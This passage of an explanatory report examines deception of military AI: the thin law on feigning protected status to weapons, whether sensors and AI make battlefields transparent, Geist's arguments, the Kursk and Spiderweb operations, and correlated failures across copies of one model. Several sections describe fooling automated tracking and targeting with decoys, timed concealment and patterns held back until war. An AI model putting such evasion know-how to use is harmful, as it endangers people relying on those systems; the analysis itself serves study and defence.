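Kwik found no binding rule written specifically for deceiving AI, so most of the answers above come from scholars and expert handbooks, which can influence governments but don't bind them. The Case Matrix Network says there is no international case law on the crime of treacherous killing or wounding. In 2020 Price wrote that states hadn't used cyber weapons enough in war to develop customs about treachery by computer. A group that includes Kwik is drafting a manual on AI in warfare between 2025 and 2027, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Jonathan Kwik*. The manual will carry more weight if governments adopt its positions in their own military manuals or cite them in protests or prosecutions.

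Evidence will be a problem even if governments agree on the rules. To prove that someone used a pattern to feign protected status, investigators would need records showing that the deceived weapon reported an ambulance rather than nothing. They would also need evidence that the deceiver knew the pattern had this effect. The army that owns the weapon may be the only source of these records, and publishing them would show the enemy which deception had worked.

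## Does AI make the battlefield transparent, and how far can armies rely on it?

AI and cheap sensors have made troops and vehicles much easier to find, but they don't reveal what an enemy intends to do, and armies still surprise each other. Armies can rely on AI most for tasks where mistakes do little harm and are noticed quickly.

### The case for transparency

Predictions of a transparent battlefield are older than today's AI. In 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, then head of the US Air Force, expected forces would soon be able to target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, later wrote that militaries "will have great difficulty hiding from or surprising one another", in a passage quoted in *Transcending the fog of war*.

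Along the main front in Ukraine, much of this has come true. Drones watch almost continuously, and Ryan and Singer note that analysts use a free NASA fire-spotting service to estimate where artillery is active. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putting Putin on the back foot* (2024) reports that Russia has paired its drones with guided missiles and bombs, which makes it very hard for Ukrainians to move without drawing fire. A paper from the US Army's training command, *How Ukraine Overcame the Transparent Battlefield to Achieve Operational Surprise in Kursk* (Boyer and Becker, 2024), argues that this surveillance keeps both sides from gathering enough forces for a large attack. Russia has sent forward small groups of infantry instead.

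Ukraine's failed counteroffensive of 2023 shows the danger of massing forces, but it is weaker evidence of what sensors can do than it looks. Russia knew in advance where the main attack would come, which the study that Ryan and Singer quote attributes largely to leaked secrets, public statements and compromised Ukrainian communications. Russia had also laid deep minefields, so we can't tell from Ukraine's losses how much surveillance contributed to them.

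### Why more data may not lift the fog

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes the main theoretical case against the idea that AI makes the battlefield transparent in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Lin (2025) explains the book's two central arguments in a review of the same title.

Some data will be false, so an army needs a way to decide which data to ignore. Suppose a radar detects what looks like a launcher in a wood, but a satellite photograph shows only trees. The radar may have detected a launcher hidden under a net or a metal reflector placed as a decoy. Software can choose between them only by assuming how often the enemy uses nets and reflectors, and the enemy can change that at any time.

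Geist's other argument comes from the theory of computation. Suppose a sensor detects ten identical vehicles, and an hour later it detects ten in different places. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the first ten with the second. A third look an hour later raises the number of possible histories to 13 trillion. If the enemy adds ten decoys, the number rises to about 6 × 10³⁶. Computers can quickly find the best match between two sets without trying every combination, but nobody knows a method that is quick in every case for three or more sets.

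Tracking software therefore takes shortcuts, such as ruling out any match that would require a truck to drive at 300 kilometres an hour. A deceiver can exploit this by covering a real launcher and, ten minutes later, uncovering a decoy ten kilometres away. The software may conclude that one launcher drove there at 60 kilometres an hour and stop searching where the real one is hidden.

Lin points out two limits to the computational argument. It applies to the worst possible situations, which may never arise, and an approximate answer may be good enough. But an enemy has every reason to make the situation difficult, so an army can't count on an average case. Under Geist's theory, no system can be guaranteed to see everything, but the theory doesn't predict how often a real system would fail.

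Whether partial knowledge is enough depends on the goal. An army that finds a third of the trucks on a road can make the road very costly to use. A country planning to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear missiles in one strike needs to find almost every one. If the enemy has 50 mobile launchers and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each, the chance of finding them all is

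0.95⁵⁰ = 8%

Geist's argument is therefore much stronger against a disarming nuclear strike than against hunting trucks.

Geist and Blumenthal argue in an earlier article, *Military Deception* (2019), that AI may help hiders more than searchers. Hiders have complete data on their own forces and can use it to design false signatures, while searchers have to learn from noisy and possibly false data. Geist and Blumenthal imagine "fog of war machines", automated planners that would use decoys, false signals and real equipment to confuse both software and analysts, though no public account describes one in use.

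Automation may also help deceivers, because a trick that fools one copy of a program fools every copy, whereas one of twenty analysts looking at the same picture may notice that something is wrong. But the program stays the same only until someone retrains it. Ukrainian commanders told Ryan and Singer that drone operations change every two to three weeks. Searchers there are evidently learning too, because decoys no longer convince them without heat sources, occasional radio transmissions and vehicle tracks.

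### What Russia knew before Kursk

On 6 August 2024 Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region with roughly 11,000 troops, who advanced as much as 35 kilometres within days (Evans 2025). In *Ukraine's Kursk Incursion*, an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, Evans concludes that surprise is still possible on a "partially transparent battlefield".

Russia's sensors failed partly because there were few of them. Boyer and Becker write that Russian surveillance was weaker around Kursk than elsewhere, and that Ukraine weakened it further by jamming communications and using small drones to destroy larger reconnaissance drones. Ukraine's top commander planned the attack with a few senior officers, and most of the troops learned of it only hours beforehand.

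But Russian authorities reportedly knew that Ukrainian troops were gathering in the neighbouring Sumy region. Documents seized in Kursk included a February 2024 warning of a rapid advance up to 80 kilometres into Russia and a June warning that named the town of Sudzha as a target, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Knew of Possible Ukrainian Incursion Into Kursk Months in Advance* (2024). The Guardian examined the documents but couldn't verify them independently. The warnings also look more impressive in hindsight, because we don't know how many other Russian warnings predicted attacks that never came.

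Ukraine made the build-up easy to misread. Its leaders said they couldn't mount a counteroffensive before spring 2025, and the military announced that its 61st Brigade was going to Vovchansk, in another region. When senior officers in the brigade heard that they would be entering Russia instead, they thought that was a bluff aimed at the Russians. Russia had also beaten back small raids across the border and, in Evans's view, couldn't imagine a larger one. She thinks both may have reinforced its decision to leave the border weakly defended.

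Better sensors and analysis would not have fixed all of the failure. Russian border units had only 60 to 70 per cent of their troops, according to one of the documents, cited in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces experimenting with innovative techniques in Kursk region*. Boyer and Becker think Russia knowingly accepted a risk there, partly because it believed its nuclear weapons would deter an invasion. A perfect count of the vehicles in Sumy might not have changed that decision.

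None of these accounts says that Russia used AI to watch the border. Kursk therefore shows that an army under surveillance can still achieve surprise, but not that anyone fooled an algorithm. It also doesn't show that Ukraine could have done the same on the main front, where Russia had many more drones and troops.

### Trucks outside the air bases

In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases with drones hidden in the roofs of wooden cabins on ordinary trucks. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, the roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones, costing $600 to $1,000 each, flew to the nearby bases. Ukraine said it hit more than 40 aircraft. CEPA's *One Year On, Ukraine's Airfield Blitz Still Echoes* cites estimates of at least 12 destroyed and three damaged, but says the true numbers may be higher.

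Russia's air defences failed to detect the small, low-flying drones, which were launched too close to the bases to give much warning. The trucks carrying them had crossed Russia in plain view. Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that one driver noticed a cabin roof had shifted, found drones inside and phoned his employer, who was working for Ukraine. The employer told him that the cabins were hunting shelters and the drones were for watching wildlife. The driver believed this and had the roof repaired.

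A camera at a checkpoint would have recorded a truck carrying a wooden cabin, and software that labelled it "truck" would have been right. To detect the danger, Russia would have needed to suspect that trucks could launch drones, then search many harmless trucks. It can do that now, but searching for cabins won't find drones hidden in something else.

CSIS thinks AI probably helped the Ukrainian drones find weak points on the aircraft, though nobody has confirmed this publicly. There is no sign that the operation deceived a Russian AI system. The operation took 18 months to prepare, and CEPA doubts Ukraine could easily repeat it.

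### A camera above a trench

The false radio call at Pokrovsk in January 2025, described earlier, shows that an army can see a position clearly without knowing who holds it. Ukraine had a thermal camera directly above the trench, but its command post didn't know which side was inside until the call drew the occupants out. Russia also intercepted the call successfully, which is how the deception reached its forces.

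According to an October 2026 account in War on the Rocks, Ukrainians at Pokrovsk pretended to hold some positions while evacuating survivors from others. Its author proposes using coordinated false signals against automated targeting in the same way, though he sells decoys and hasn't observed the effect on software. He expects any advantage to be short-lived, because an enemy can retrain its software on decoys it has identified.

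The same article describes Operation Vivaldi, in which Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove in September 2026. The corps attacked Russian drone pilots and electronic warfare equipment, and claims to have suppressed around 20,000 drones. It also used feints and false signatures to suggest a different plan, and its commander called deception a key factor. That assessment comes from the winning side, and even if it is true, the corps needed to suppress many of Russia's drones as well as mislead the people watching the rest.

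### One flaw in every copy

Since deception still works, armies have reason to be cautious about depending on AI. The main concern is that copies of the same model fail together. Suppose an army has 100 drones, and each has a 10 per cent chance of missing its target because of camouflage:

| | Average number of failures | Chance that at least 20 fail | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
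| Each drone fails independently | 10 | 0.2% | Practically zero |
| All the drones share one flaw | 10 | 10% | 10% |

A test that reports only the average failure rate can't distinguish these two fleets. A commander could compensate for failures in the first by sending a few extra drones, but extra copies wouldn't help the second.

The flaw may also stay hidden until a war begins. Ryan and Singer list a maxim, named after the political scientist Robert Axelrod, that it is sometimes best to hold back a means of deception until it can do the most good. A country that discovers a pattern its rival's drones can't recognise should keep it off its vehicles in peacetime. The rival could then run years of successful exercises without learning of the weakness.

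An ordinary software error shows how serious a shared flaw can be. On 25 February 1991 a US Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's timing error grew the longer its computer ran. After 100 hours it had reached about a third of a second, so the radar looked for the Scud more than half a kilometre from the right place. Other Patriots had the same flaw, but it had much less effect on those that crews restarted often. Israel had reported the problem two weeks earlier, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

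### People, updates and cheap weapons

Those who favour relying more on AI can reply that people make disastrous mistakes too. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while the ship's computer correctly recorded it climbing. Human errors can also spread through an organisation, since officers share training, doctrine and beliefs. Many Russian commanders, for example, seem to have made the same wrong assumption about Kursk.

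After a mistake, an army can correct the software on every drone faster than it can retrain thousands of officers. Because the drones share software, both a failure and its repair affect the whole fleet. But a fix can arrive too late, as it did at Dhahran, even though it already existed. An army also has to notice a deception before it can begin to fix it.

An army can also accept more failed attacks when its weapons are cheap. Suppose a $6,000 drone destroys a loaded truck worth $100,000 on one flight in four. Each destroyed truck then costs the attacker an average of $24,000 in drones. If new paint on the trucks halves the success rate, the cost rises to $48,000, which is still well below the truck's value. But this calculation doesn't include the harm done when a drone mistakenly attacks something else, such as a bus full of civilians.

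### Three tasks compared

The case for relying on AI is therefore best judged one task at a time, by asking what an error costs, whether anyone can check the answer before acting, and how soon the army can learn from a mistake:

| Task | Cost of missing a real threat | Cost of a false alarm | Chance to check | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting trucks with drones | A truck gets through | A wasted drone, or dead civilians | Seconds, if the video link works | Days or weeks |
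| Missile defence | A hit on a city, ship or base | A wasted interceptor, or an airliner shot down | Seconds to minutes | Fast under repeated raids, very slow before a first attack |
| Strategic warning | A surprise attack | A needless mobilisation, or war | Weeks for a troop build-up, minutes for a missile launch | Years, because real cases are rare |

An army can rely heavily on AI to search a road for trucks, because another drone can look for any truck the first one misses and daily flights quickly produce new data. Deciding to attack needs more care, because civilians may use the same road. If the video link works, an operator can reject a bus as a target in a second or two. If it doesn't, the army should send the drone only where it has good reason to expect no civilians, and accept that some trucks will escape.

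Missile defence crews have less choice, because they can't study every object in a large raid. They have to rely mostly on other sensors and on limits set in advance, such as which speeds and directions allow automatic fire. These limits can fail too. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the crew fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet. Switching to automatic fire only during a raid, with civil aircraft kept away, reduces the danger of shooting down the wrong aircraft.

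The kind of raid also matters. Ukraine faces drones almost every night, so its crews can correct mistakes. They also need not identify every decoy, because one Ukrainian interceptor drone costs $2,500, according to War on the Rocks, which is cheap enough to use on a drone that may be unarmed. A defence against nuclear missiles gets no such practice and may first see the enemy's latest decoys during the attack itself. Above the atmosphere, light decoys also follow the same path as heavy warheads because there is no air to slow them.

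Strategic warning is the worst task to leave to AI, even though analysts often have more time for it. Suppose software detects every real preparation for war but gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of other weeks. Over 50 years, it would give about 26 false alarms, while there may be only one real attack. An enemy can also cause more false alarms deliberately. Before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, as Ryan and Singer recount, Egypt convinced Israel that its preparations were routine exercises. Software trained on earlier exercises could easily have classified them as exercises too.

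AI can still help by counting vehicles and noticing changes that analysts would miss. People then have to ask whether the evidence fits what they know of the enemy's aims, and look for a source the enemy doesn't control. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and because ground radar hadn't confirmed these. Sunlight on clouds had caused the error. Petrov's expectation about American strategy was the kind of knowledge that Geist argues can't come from sensor data alone.

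Deception could make nuclear war more or less likely. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Geist's hopeful view that AI-assisted deception could preserve deterrence, because no country could be sure of finding all of its rival's weapons. But he and Blumenthal warned in 2019 that countries would feel less secure if they couldn't tell what a rival was hiding. Both can be true, since false data may protect one country's missiles while making its neighbour's warnings less reliable.

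Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to use AI dangerously when they are confident they could retaliate after an attack, though he notes it is still early to judge. If he is right, the states most tempted to automate their warning systems will be those that fear losing their weapons in a first strike. These states would also feel the most pressure to act on a warning before checking it.
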